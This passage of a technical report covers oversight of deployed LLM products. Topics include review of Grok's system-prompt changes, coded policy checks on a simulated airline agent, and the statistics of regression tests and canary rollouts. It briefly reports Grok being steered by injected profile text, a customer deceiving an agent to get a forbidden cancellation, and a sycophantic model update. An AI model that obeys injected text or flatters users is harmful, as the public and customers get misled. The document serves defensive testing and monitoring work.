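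xAI later published its prompts more regularly. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) reported that xAI regularly released the full prompts for several Grok products. It also reported that Anthropic published the prompts for its Claude apps, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published none for their leading systems. However, readers cannot confirm that a published prompt matches what the model receives.

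The company's formal safety policies contain little about prompt changes. The risk management framework that xAI (2025) published in August lists system prompts among its safeguards against dangerous requests. It sets numerical release thresholds for some behavior, including a dishonesty rate below 50% on a test called MASK, but it sets none for hate speech and doesn't specify who must approve a new prompt. The framework that xAI (2026) adopted in June lists events that may call for new evaluations, such as an updated model or a serious incident, but doesn't include prompt edits. Both documents focus on severe risks such as weapons and cyberattacks, so xAI may have other procedures for ordinary changes.

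Later failures provide mixed evidence. A week after the July incident, xAI changed the prompts again to fix two faults in Grok 4, then its newest model (Willison, 2025). Grok had been searching the web for its surname and finding the "MechaHitler" meme, and it had looked up Musk's views when users asked for its opinion. This time xAI found the faults, explained them and published its corrections. In August 2026, however, Grok posted offensive messages after people exploited a loophole involving X users' profile text (International Business Times UK, 2026), so text written by strangers could still control what it said in public.

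Grok's image tool allegedly failed on a larger scale. *State lawsuits target missing guardrails in Grok* (O'Shei, 2026) summarizes suits in which Virginia and Oregon accuse the company of knowingly failing to block sexualized images of real people. Virginia cites an estimate of three million sexualized images in ten days around the start of 2026, about 23,000 of them depicting children. These allegations concern missing safeguards in a different product, so they don't show whether xAI's review of prompt changes now works.

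*Former xAI engineer alleges he was fired after raising Grok safety concerns* (Mullick, 2026) describes a lawsuit by Devin Kim, who claims that xAI dismissed him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety findings to its leaders. xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, had not publicly responded as of June 2026. The lawsuit raises the question of who could have blocked a release. If Kim is right, better tests would have done little good without managers willing to act on them.

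### Reviewing the text that reaches the model

The May and July incidents call for different kinds of review. In May, xAI needed a technical control to prevent employees from changing the live prompt without review. For code, this control is usually a deployment system that accepts a change only after a second person approves it and lets nobody edit the live copy by hand.

In July, a reviewer needed to see the complete instructions. A deployment system can assemble the model's input for a few sample posts with both the baseline and the candidate, then show the reviewer every difference. An engineer who thought she was approving a routine code update would then have seen 11 new instructions. The servers can also calculate a fingerprint of the fixed instructions, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. If the fingerprint does not match an approved version, the bot returns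 to the last approved prompt. This should stop a secret edit like the one in May, unless the same person can also change the list of approved versions.

These barriers slow urgent repairs. When OpenAI discovered that its GPT-4o update was sycophantic, it quickly reduced the harm with a late-night prompt change. A company could let staff restore any previously approved prompt, or switch the bot off, without a second approval. New wording would still need one, since someone writing under pressure can easily introduce another fault.

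Reviewers who can see a change still have to predict its effects. The February instruction was plainly objectionable, so any colleague would probably have questioned it, but a reviewer might have approved an instruction to keep replies human and engaging. To find the effects of wording like this, the company has to compare the bot's behavior before and after the change.

Even outsiders can do part of this work. According to The Decoder, New York Times reporters put 41 political questions to Grok through the API, using system prompts that xAI had published at different times. When asked whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer without neutral statistics under the May 16 prompt but answered directly under the July 6 prompt. xAI could have run the same comparison before releasing either prompt and decided whether it wanted Grok's answers to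 change.

Testing with single questions would probably have missed much of the July fault, because Grok was copying the tone of the posts around it. A better test set would include whole threads, some hostile, and cases where Grok had already written a bad reply. A shadow test on real posts could supply fresh examples, though it would understate a fault that worsens over several exchanges.

### An airline agent with coded checks

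Software can stop some policy violations, those that are actions, before they happen. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested this on the airline part of τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks. The agent has a written policy and tools for reading and changing bookings. GPT-4.1 plays the customer. A run succeeds if the airline's database is in the right state at the end.

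The benchmark's tools are deliberately permissive. The cancellation tool checks that a booking exists and then cancels it, even if the written policy forbids the cancellation. The agent receives no error and may tell the customer that everything went well. With GPT-4o mini, an older and inexpensive model, 78% of observed failures left the database incorrect without any tool reporting an error.

The researchers placed four deterministic checks between the agent and these tools. Each is ordinary code that always gives the same answer for the same data. One decides whether the agent may cancel a booking. Another covers free baggage, and a third prevents changes to the number of passengers, which the policy never allows. The fourth blocks changes to any record the agent has not read during the session.

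The cancellation check uses the fare, the time of booking, any insurance and whether the customer has already flown part of the trip. Suppose an airline allows customers with the cheapest fare to cancel only within 24 hours of booking, unless they have insurance. A customer booked three days ago without insurance but tells the agent he booked this morning.

1. The agent believes him and calls the cancellation tool with his booking number.
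2. The software holds the call and passes it to the check.
3. The check reads the booking in the database, where it finds the cheapest fare, no insurance and a booking time 72 hours ago.
4. It rejects the call and gives the agent the reason. The cancellation tool never runs, so the booking stays as it was.
5. The agent can explain the refusal, offer the customer something the policy allows, or try again.

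The check does not use the customer's account of events, so a customer cannot get past it by lying to the agent. In a benchmark task involving a similar deception, agents with the checks succeeded in all 16 runs, while each version without them succeeded at most once in 16.

If the check crashes, the researchers' software lets the agent's call go ahead. This prevents a faulty check from stopping legitimate work, but it also removes the protection without warning. For large refunds, a company might prefer to stop the action and bring in a member of staff.

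### Success rates with and without the checks

The researchers ran each of the 50 airline tasks five times with the checks and five times without. They then repeated the GPT-4o mini experiment with 15 new runs per task and also tried GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. In the table, a check "fired" if it blocked at least one action in a task.

| Agent and tasks | Success without checks | Success with checks |
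|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, all 50 tasks | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, all 50 tasks, repeated | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| GPT-4o mini, 26 tasks where a check fired | 13.8% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4o mini, other 24 tasks | 46.7% | 51.7% |
| GPT-5.2, all 50 tasks | 61.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.2, 18 tasks where a check fired | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.2, other 32 tasks | 76.9% | 74.4% |

The gain for GPT-4o mini is fairly reliable for this set of tasks, because it was almost the same when the experiment was repeated. It also occurred mostly where the checks blocked something, as one would expect if the checks caused the gain.

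The result for GPT-5.2 is less certain. On tasks where a check fired, successful runs doubled from 30 to 60 out of 90. On the other tasks, they fell from 123 to 119 out of 160, which could easily be chance. The overall gain was 10.4 percentage points, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 20.8, and Reddy and colleagues did not repeat this part of the experiment. They also sorted the tasks after seeing where the checks fired. The doubling therefore applies only to tasks on which this model attempted forbidden changes, and a company should not expect the same improvement across all its work.

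A check blocked GPT-5.2 in 43 of its 250 runs, which is useful evidence that a better model does not remove the problem. However, GPT-5.2 is now several versions old, and newer models may attempt fewer forbidden changes.

The checks had a larger benefit when success meant completing a task in all five runs. By that measure, they raised GPT-4o mini's success rate from 8% (four of 50 tasks) to 26% (13 tasks). Consistency matters to an airline because each customer gets only one attempt, and an agent that follows the cancellation policy with one customer may break it with another.

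The checks could not make the agent finish its work. In one task, GPT-4o mini repeatedly got the same rejection and failed all five times. With GPT-5.2, three tasks where checks fired had lower success rates than before. The score depends on the final state of the database, so it is weak evidence of how clearly the agent explained a refusal to the customer.

The results may not carry over to other businesses. The researchers wrote the checks from the airline's policy and tested them on tasks governed by the same policy. They did not test whether a more forceful prompt would have helped as much with honest customers. The checks gave no benefit in part of the retail section of τ²-bench, where the tools already enforce many rules. Successful runs fell from 40 to 37 out of 64, and the researchers attributed most of the loss to a programming error that blocked corrected attempts. A company that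 controls its own refund tool can usually build the rule into the tool instead of maintaining a separate check.

### False blocks

A check can be consistent and still enforce the wrong rule, so the researchers compared each blocked action with the benchmark's reference solution. They counted a block as false if the solution included the blocked action. The audit covered five candidate checks, including the four from the main experiment and one concerning the basic economy fare.

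| Check | Blocks | False blocks | Precision (share of blocks that were right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 0 | 100% |
| Read the record first | 90 | 20 | 78% |
| Baggage | 42 | 40 | 5% |
| Basic economy fare | 18 | 3 | 83% |
| Number of passengers | 9 | 0 | 100% |

The cancellation check produced nearly all the improvement. When the researchers removed one check at a time from the full set of five, only removing the cancellation check lowered the success rate. The passenger check did not raise the rate, even though it made no false blocks. Stopping a forbidden change protects the record, but the agent may still fail to do what the customer was entitled to.

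The harm from a false block depends on what the agent can do next. After one of the 20 false blocks by the check that requires reading first, the agent could look up the record and try again, which takes a little time and some tokens. A false baggage block is worse because the check has misapplied the allowance, and another lookup will not change the result. The customer then has to find a human to get a bag the airline owes her.

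An agent can attempt the same forbidden cancellation several times in one run, so 161 blocks are not 161 separate situations. The audit omits forbidden changes that the checks failed to stop, so a check with perfect precision could still miss many violations.

Precision also depends on how often the agent tries to break the rules. Suppose a shop's assistant attempts 1,000 refunds a day, of which 10 break the rules. A check that stops all 10 and wrongly blocks 1% of the other 990 has a precision of about 50%. If a better model attempts only two forbidden refunds, the precision falls to about 17%, although the check works as well as before. The shop should therefore also track the share of legitimate refunds that the check blocks, which stays at 1%.

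A check is software and needs its own release process. The shop can first run it in shadow mode, recording what it would have blocked without blocking the agent's actions. Staff who read 42 such records for the baggage check would have found the error before any customer did. When the returns period changes from 30 days to 14, the team has to update the check, the prompt and the documents together. Otherwise the assistant may promise refunds that the check then blocks.

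Once a check is reliable, the team can use its record of blocked actions to evaluate later releases. If attempted violations rise from 10 to 60 a day after a prompt change, that is an early sign of a regression, even if the check blocked every forbidden refund. The team can also count attempts in tests and make compliance a condition of release, although a test with no violations does not prove that the rate is zero.

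### Rules about tone and hateful speech

Coded checks work when a program can use the proposed action and the current records to determine whether the action follows the policy. For example, a program can check a refund's amount, date and customer number. Whether a reply is hateful depends on its meaning, which can change with the posts around it. A ban on the word "Hitler" would block an answer to a student's history question but allow an insinuation about Jewish surnames. Enforcing Grok's rules against hate speech therefore requires methods that assess meaning, and these can make mistakes.

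Simple code can still confirm that Grok is using an approved prompt and raise an alarm when the same unusual phrase appears in hundreds of unrelated replies. Such an alarm could have caught the May fault within minutes, without anyone having to define acceptable political speech. It would have been less reliable in July, when Grok's offensive replies took many forms.

A classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories, can check each reply before Grok posts it. xAI added a similar step on July 8 but published no error rates for it. xAI can accept more false blocks than an airline can, because missing a harmless joke hurts a user much less than missing a refund hurts a customer. xAI could therefore set a strict threshold for replies about ethnic groups or named private individuals, and send uncertain cases to human reviewers. However, too strict a threshold would also block replies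 to people who ask Grok to explain or rebut a hateful claim.

The classifier needs tests in every language the bot replies in. Anti-Defamation League research, reported in *The Jerusalem Post*, found that widely used chatbots were worse at identifying and rejecting antisemitism in Persian than in English. The study tested chatbots, not classifiers, but a classifier built on a similar model could easily have the same weakness, and an English-only evaluation would not reveal it.

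A canary rollout would have limited the number of bad replies in July, but it offers less protection on X than in an ordinary service because each reply is public, and a single one about breaking into a man's house can reach a large audience. A small canary may also look safer than the full release, because people who enjoy provoking the bot have not yet found the fault and told others. xAI would do better to start with a shadow test on hostile threads, then have staff read the canary's replies as they appear.

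The company also needs a rule for when to stop. For example, if the classifier holds back ten times as many replies in an hour as usual, the software could restore the previous version or suspend the bot until someone investigates. The classifier could still misjudge individual replies, but ordinary code can detect a sharp rise in the number held back, even when no one is watching.

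## How small a regression a test or partial rollout can detect

A tenfold rise in blocked replies is easy to detect, but most regressions are much smaller. To recognize one, a team has to know how much its scores vary when nothing has changed. Arnob (2026), in *LLM regression testing*, measured this by running a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, ten times on the same 150 mathematics problems with the same prompt, settings and provider. The scores ranged from 81.3% to 86.0%, and 10 of the 45 pairs of runs (22%) differed by 3 points or more. Treating a 3-point gap as a real change would therefore have produced ten false alarms. A paired test, which compares two runs problem by problem, produced none.

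This was a small test by a consultancy, using one old model and one kind of task, so scores for other products may vary more or less. A test that raises no false alarms can still miss real regressions. Arnob calculated that one run of the 150 problems could reliably detect only a change of 8.15 points or more.

### Variation between runs and the choice of cases

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes two sources of uncertainty in a score. Prediction noise arises because a model can answer the same question differently on each run. Data noise comes from the choice of questions, since other sets would be equally suitable for the test. For example, if one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52, a different 100 questions could easily reverse the order, even if each model always answers a given question the same way.

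The standard error measures how far a score typically falls from the true pass rate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for a pass rate *p* on *n* independent questions:

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Arnob's model averaged about 84% on 150 problems, which gives a standard error of 3.0 points. A single run is compatible with a true rate from about 78% to 90% (the 95% range, or 1.96 standard errors either way). Halving that range takes four times as many problems.

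The formula covers both prediction noise and noise from the choice of problems. Arnob's ten scores had a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, all of it prediction noise because the problems never changed. The squares of the two components add up to the square of the total, so the choice of problems accounts for about 2.5 points. Averaging ten runs removes most of the prediction noise but none of the noise from the choice of problems.

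Related questions also give less information than the same number of independent ones. Miller describes a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, where the correct standard error was three times what the simple formula gives. If an online shop's test set has ten rewordings of each customer's question, 300 cases may give little more information than 30.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical answers

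Teams often try to remove prediction noise by setting the temperature to zero, so that the software always picks the most probable token. Arnob's scores still varied by 0.67 points across five runs at this setting, because one answer changed. *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments* reports that accuracy varied by up to 15% across ten runs of five hosted models on eight tasks, at settings that should have given identical answers.

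Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this variation to the number of requests a server processes together. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. For example, when rounding to three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. A busy server processes more requests together, which can change the order of the additions. The resulting difference is usually tiny, but it can change which of two nearly equally likely tokens the model picks, and the rest of the answer then continues from that token.

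The lab sent one request about the physicist Richard Feynman to a Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab used software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses matched. In a speed test, this software took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. A company that rents its model cannot install the software. Fixing the random seed does not help, because a seed controls only the random choice of tokens, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains.

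Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. If customers receive answers at a temperature of 0.7, a test at zero measures a different system. Lowering the temperature can also increase data noise, which is the variation in the score that comes from which questions are in the set. For example, the model may start to always get a question right that it used to get right 60% of the time, and always get one wrong that it used to get right 40% of the time.

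### How many cases a comparison needs

Suppose a shop's assistant answers 85% of questions correctly, and a new prompt would lower this to 82%, a loss similar to the 3% drop that Anthropic's prompt ablation found in 2026. The shop accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (5% significance) and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size (80% power). If each version answers its own independent set of questions, the number needed per version is:

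*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / *d*²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two pass rates and *d* is the difference between them. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to 5% significance and 80% power. For pass rates of 0.85 and 0.82, the formula gives about 2,400 questions per version. With 50 questions per version, the shop could reliably detect only a fall to about 61% or lower.

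The shop can manage with far fewer questions if both versions answer the same ones, because a hard question then lowers both scores. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, adapt a 1947 test by the statistician Quinn McNemar that uses only the cases where the two versions' results differ. If *f* is the share of such cases, the number needed becomes:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*f* − *d*²) / *d*²

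If 8% of results differ between the two versions, the shop needs about 700 questions answered by both to detect a 3-point fall. It should expect about 56 results to differ, with 38 or 39 new mistakes and the rest corrections. The test checks whether that split is more uneven than coin tosses would be likely to produce. If 16% of results differ, as they might after a major rewrite of the prompt, the shop needs nearly 1,400 questions to detect the same fall.

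The rise from 84% to 91% in the earlier example of 100 saved questions could be chance. The new version corrected 14 mistakes and made 7 new ones. Under the test, a split at least that uneven would occur about 19% of the time if the versions were equally good. The four new mistakes on refunds, with no corrections, are not statistically significant either. But there are only four, so somebody can read the answers and see whether the assistant has started to misapply a rule.

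Kübler and colleagues at Amazon reran an unchanged 8-billion-parameter model and found that 1.3% of its results changed. When they ran compressed versions of the model, which are cheaper to serve, about 4% to 13% changed. On a larger model, they found a statistically significant fall of only 0.3 points using about 20,000 questions. By their formula, however, a test of that size would detect such a fall only about two times in three.

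They also suggest dropping questions whose results are unlikely to change. In one set of 12,032 questions, 5,604 gave the same result in all of ten slightly randomized runs. Removing them cut the set nearly in half but kept more than 85% of the differing results in two later comparisons. This works well for testing faster serving software. It is riskier for a prompt change, which may make the model fail a question it has always answered correctly, so the shop should keep its refund cases even if their results look stable.

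Asking each question several times reduces prediction noise further. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that the scores of two models tested on separate questions must typically differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant. Testing both models on the same questions lowers this to 8 points, and averaging many answers to each question lowers it to between 2 and 4.

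Arnob calculates that five repeats would reduce his smallest detectable change from 8.15 to 3.6 points. We would expect that reduction if all the uncertainty came from reruns, as it does when the two versions are identical. But a new prompt usually helps on some problems and hurts on others, and repeats do not reduce the uncertainty this adds, so his figure is optimistic for a real release.

### Small faults hidden in an average

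Suppose a fault lowers the success rate from 85% to 65%, but only in 0.8% of requests, the share that Anthropic's routing fault affected at first. The overall success rate then falls by 0.16 percentage points. A team would need about 780,000 graded requests per version to detect that drop.

If the team knows which servers to suspect, it can compare about 70 answers from them with 70 from the others. That is enough because the fault makes a difference of 20 points on those servers, compared with 0.16 points when averaged over all servers. If the team doesn't know which servers to suspect, it can divide the requests among, say, 50 groups of servers and test each group. Testing that many groups requires a stricter threshold to avoid false alarms, but about 150 answers per group, or 7,500 in total, are enough.

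Splitting requests into groups helps only if the fault affects some groups more than others. If the team splits requests by country but the fault affects one type of chip, every country's average may fall by the same 0.16 points. Splitting by user helps when the same people keep getting bad answers, as they do when a router sends a whole conversation to one server. The team could count the users with three or more failures in a day, a number that would rise noticeably even if the average barely moved.

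The same approach applies to test cases. *CASPER* (2026) cites Ma and colleagues' argument that teams should look for regressions in slices, or groups of related cases on which the model performs similarly. Kübler and colleagues' test for this purpose finds the task with the most significant decline, then simulates how large the worst decline would usually be by chance. In their simulations, it was the best method when only one task had got worse, while pooling all the cases was best when the decline was widespread. A team that does not know what kind of fault to expect can run both, but will get a few more false alarms.

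### Repeated checks during a canary rollout

A canary rollout cannot compare both versions on the same cases, because each customer talks to only one version. With 5% of its traffic on the candidate, the shop needs about 1,350 graded conversations from the canary and 19 times as many from the baseline to detect the fall from 85% to 82%. At 10,000 conversations a day, collecting them takes just under three days.

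Few teams would wait that long without looking at the results, since a serious fault could harm customers in the meantime. But each look at an ordinary significance test adds to the chance of a false alarm. According to Spotify's *peeking problem*, five looks raise the false alarm rate from 5% to about 14%. Miller, in *How Not To Run an A/B Test*, puts it at 26.1% for someone who checks after every observation and gives up after 150 observations. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015) point out in *Always Valid Inference* that the rate reaches 100% for someone willing to keep checking indefinitely.

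Sequential tests correct for this. Some fix the number of looks in advance and set a stricter threshold for each, while others let the team look at any time. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes a test of the second kind for canary rollouts at Netflix. It computes a range around the measured difference between the two versions that has at least a 95% chance of containing the true difference throughout the rollout. The software stops the canary as soon as the range excludes zero. It can also accept the candidate once the whole range lies within a tolerance the developers chose, so that a harmless release does not stay in testing indefinitely.

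Lindon and colleagues simulated 100 rollouts in which the old and new versions were identical, and checked for a difference after every pair of observations. Two ordinary tests raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of the rollouts, while the sequential test raised none. In a real rollout at Netflix, the sequential test detected slower video starts after about 65 seconds. In another, it took 11 seconds to detect a bug that stopped some videos from playing. Netflix's earlier method would have needed at least 30 minutes.

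Sequential tests are most useful to an LLM team for measures that arrive quickly, such as response time and token use. They are unlikely to catch bad answers within seconds, because complaints arrive late. They also need more data to detect a small change than a test run only once. By the formulas in Lindon and colleagues' paper, the confidence interval after 1,000 observations is about twice as wide, so a sequential test needs roughly four times as many observations to reach the same precision.

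A team cannot change the test cases partway through a sequential test. A shop that adds 40 hard refund questions on the second day is no longer measuring what it measured on the first. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) recommends freezing the set during each round of testing and restarting the evidence from zero when new cases are added.

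### Many metrics and rules with no observed violations

A canary dashboard may show many metrics, such as response time, cost and complaints. If a team tests 20 independent metrics at 5% significance and the release has changed none of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real metrics tend to move together, which lowers that figure, but a team that blocks a release whenever any metric looks bad will still block many harmless releases.

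One remedy is to divide the 5% among the metrics and test each at 0.25%. This keeps the overall false alarm rate below 5%, but each test needs nearly twice as much data for the same power. Johari and colleagues instead show how to limit the expected share of alarms that are false, which is less strict and misses fewer real changes. It is usually simpler to choose two or three metrics in advance that can block a release and use the others to investigate.

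Rare policy violations need a different calculation, because a test may find none. If the true violation rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper bound of about 3/*n*, a rule that *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. After 300 conversations without a violation, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 would take 30,000 trials without a violation.

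Medical researchers use the rule for side effects that no patient in a trial has had. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to also ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. If an LLM judge detects only half of all violations, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. The trials must also resemble real use, and polite test questions do not show what the assistant will do when a user tries to trick it. For a firm rule such as the 30-day refund limit, a coded check on the refund tool is therefore cheaper and safer than tens of thousands of test conversations.

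### Setting a threshold from the costs of errors

The conventional 5% significance level ignores how serious a mistake would be. Mudge, Baker and colleagues (2012), in *Setting an Optimal α That Minimizes Errors in Null Hypothesis Significance Tests*, propose choosing the level that minimizes false alarms and misses combined. A team can weight the two errors by their seriousness and by how often it expects a real effect.

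Suppose the shop tests each candidate on 700 shared questions, with 8% of results differing. Out of 1,000 candidates, 100 would lower the pass rate by 3 points and 900 would leave it unchanged. Blocking a harmless candidate costs $2,000 in delay and investigation. The last two columns give the total cost of both errors if releasing a harmful candidate costs $20,000 or $200,000, respectively.

| Block if the score falls by more than | Harmless candidates blocked | Harmful candidates released | Total cost at $20,000 per miss | Total cost at $200,000 per miss |
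|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 288 | 1 | $596,000 | $776,000 |
| 1.0 points | 158 | 3 | $376,000 | $916,000 |
| 1.5 points | 72 | 8 | $304,000 | $1,744,000 |
| 2.1 points (the 5% convention) | 22 | 20 | $444,000 | $4,044,000 |

Of these thresholds, 1.5 points is the cheapest when a miss costs $20,000, and 0.5 points is the cheapest when a miss costs $200,000. The conventional threshold costs more than the cheapest option in both cases because it lets through a fifth of the harmful candidates.

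The shop can only estimate these inputs, using its past releases for the share of harmful candidates, and refunds, staff time and lost customers for the cost of a miss. If it has no useful history, *Can expected error costs justify testing a hypothesis at multiple alpha levels* describes a simpler method that balances the costs of the two errors without estimating how common real effects are. Regressions also vary in size, so the shop should repeat the calculation for a 1-point and a 10-point fall.

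The shop can use the same costs to decide how large the test should be. With 1,400 questions and a threshold of 1.5 points, it would block about 21 harmless candidates and release about two harmful ones. At $20,000 per miss, the total cost would fall from $304,000 to about $90,000, a saving of $214 per candidate. The larger test is worthwhile if the shop can run and grade the extra 700 questions for less than that.

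## Two automated release gates tested in 2026

A team that has chosen a threshold for each measure still needs a rule for turning the results into one decision. It can combine them into a single score, or set a limit for each measure that good results on other measures cannot offset. Alexandre Maiorano of Lumytics published a design of each type in 2026. *LLM Readiness Harness* describes a weighted score plus a hard rule on policy, and *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* describes a gate with five separate thresholds.

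### The readiness score

The readiness harness runs a candidate on a set of test cases and records six measures. Workflow success is the share of tasks the system completes correctly, such as sending a support ticket to the right team. Policy compliance is the share of outputs that break no rule. Faithfulness estimates how well the retrieved documents support an answer, and retrieval is the share of questions for which the search found a relevant document. The other two are cost per task and p95 latency. The harness converts each result to a number from 0 to 1, where higher is better, and calculates:

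*R* = Σ *wᵢmᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*

Here *mᵢ* is the result on measure *i* and *wᵢ* is its weight. Both sums include only the measures available for that run. A team picks one of three sets of weights, depending on what matters most for the release.

| Measure | Cost-first weight | Risk-first weight | Latency-first weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow success | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Policy compliance | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
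| Faithfulness | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Retrieval | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Cost per task | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| p95 latency | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

Because the harness divides by the available weights, it can score tasks to which some measures don't apply, such as ticket routing, which retrieves no documents. But the formula also leaves out measures that should apply but are missing. Suppose a shop's assistant scores 0.90 on workflow, 0.95 on policy, 0.50 on faithfulness, 0.80 on cost and 0.90 on latency. Its latency-first score is 0.83. If the faithfulness grader crashes, the score rises to 0.90 because the lowest result is left out.

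In Maiorano's own runs, a measure of answer relevance returned no result every time, and the harness scored the runs without it. The harness lists missing measures next to the score, so a careful reader could notice, but an automatic threshold on the score alone would still pass the candidate. A release gate should block any candidate that lacks a result the task requires.

The hard rule on policy deals with a different weakness, which is that weighted averages let strengths in one area make up for weaknesses in another. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) discusses this long-standing criticism in connection with national and university league tables. The ratio of two weights determines how large a gain in one area is needed to offset a loss in the other. Under the latency-first weights, a five-point gain in a candidate's latency mark offsets a ten-point fall in policy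 compliance. Few shops would knowingly accept more forbidden refunds in return for faster replies. The harness therefore also rejects any run that violates the policy, however high its score. The production contracts that Chishti and colleagues proposed extend this protection to every group of tests.

### A latency weighting that barely counted latency

Maiorano ran the harness 162 times on questions that require document search. The runs covered every combination of two public question sets (one on science, one on finance), three OpenAI models, the three weightings, three numbers of retrieved documents and three random samples of 60 questions. OpenAI has since replaced all three models, but the scores still show how the formula behaves.

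On the finance questions, with five retrieved documents and latency-first weights, gpt-4.1-mini scored 0.808 and gpt-5.2 scored 0.710. The larger model, gpt-5.2, had a p95 latency of 9.0 seconds, compared with 4.0 seconds for gpt-4.1-mini.

The published figures suggest another cause. Workflow and policy do not apply to these questions, so the remaining weights add up to 0.65. Faithfulness accounts for 0.15 of that, or 23%, and latency for 0.30, or 46%.

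| Measure | gpt-4.1-mini | gpt-5.2 | Share of the weight | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.777 | 0.387 | 23% | 0.090 |
| Retrieval | 0.57 | 0.57 | 15% | 0 |
| Cost and latency together | – | – | 62% | 0.008 |
| Score | 0.808 | 0.710 | 100% | 0.098 |

Faithfulness accounts for 0.090 of the 0.098 gap, which leaves at most 0.008 for latency, even though latency has almost half the weight. If the latency score had fallen steadily from 1 at zero seconds to 0 at ten seconds, the gap would have been about 0.23 wider.

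The science questions follow the same pattern. In one sample, p95 latency was 2.7 seconds for gpt-4.1 and 8.1 seconds for gpt-5.2, yet gpt-5.2 scored 0.019 higher. Its better faithfulness added 0.022, and its slightly higher cost could account for the 0.003 difference. The two models evidently received the same latency mark. The harness can calculate that mark from a budget, and both models would get the same mark if they met a generous one. In that case, a release that slowed the product from three seconds to eight would not lower the score, even under a weighting meant to put speed first.

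Paruolo and colleagues explain why this happens. A measure's weight determines how much a given change in it affects the total, but its influence also depends on how much it varies. In their example, a dean gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administration. If publications vary much more than the other two, they account for 78% of the variation in the total. Latency is the opposite case, since every candidate had the same mark for it and it could not affect their order, whatever its weight.

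A team can find this problem by listing how much each measure contributes to the difference between candidate and baseline, as in the table above. For another check, *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (2026) recommends recalculating the ranking with other defensible methods and weights and reporting how far each position moves. If the preferred model changes when a weight goes from 0.15 to 0.20, the team should discuss the trade-off directly instead of relying on the score.

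The faithfulness result that decided the comparison is uncertain. Maiorano suggests that gpt-5.2 may have paraphrased the documents more freely, which lowers the faithfulness score, and that nobody had adapted the prompt to the newer model. No human checked the answers. On the science questions, the three models scored between 0.798 and 0.811, and each model's score varied between samples by about as much as the models differed from each other.

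The harness can also compare candidates without assigning weights to the measures. It keeps every run that no other run beats on all the chosen measures, a set known as the Pareto frontier. This avoids arbitrary weights but may not narrow the choice much. Of the 81 runs on the science questions, 42 were on the frontier. Some may have been there only because they had an easier sample of questions, so a team should compare candidates on the same sample.

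### Seeded bad prompts and an ordinary revision

None of the 162 runs ended in a decision to release or block. To test the gate itself, Maiorano used gpt-4.1 to sort support tickets from two sets, one of customer support tickets in English and German and the other of requests to an IT department. Maiorano deliberately wrote two bad prompts, one without key safety rules and one that biased the choice of queue, and compared each with the existing prompt on 60 tickets from each set. The gate rejected both prompts on both sets.

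Separately, Maiorano compared two ordinary versions of the prompt, v1 and v2, in three runs of 200 tickets per set. Version 2 replaced the queue definitions with guidance on difficult decisions and a stricter output format.

| Tickets | Change to the prompt | Policy compliance before | Policy compliance after | Published verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | Safety rules removed | 96.7% | 0% | Fail |
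| Customer support | Biased routing | 96.7% | 88.3% | Fail |
| Customer support | v1 to v2 | 97.3% | 89.0% | None |
| IT department | Safety rules removed | 93.3% | 0% | Fail |
| IT department | Biased routing | 93.3% | 91.5% | Fail |
| IT department | v1 to v2 | 95.7% | 87.5% | None |

The rejections support Maiorano's conclusion that a team needs a separate check on policy. Both bad prompts raised routing accuracy on the customer support tickets by about seven percentage points, so a gate that measured only accuracy would have accepted them.

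The results for v2 are more troubling. It lowered compliance about as much as the failed biased prompt on customer support tickets, and more than four times as much on IT tickets. Violations rose from 16 to 66 in 600 customer support results, and from 26 to 75 in 600 IT results. These drops are also better established because they come from more tickets. Although v2 was an ordinary revision, it caused the kind of regression the gate was built to stop. The published analysis in *LLM Readiness Harness* does not discuss this regression, and presents v2 mainly as a faster prompt with mixed effects on routing.

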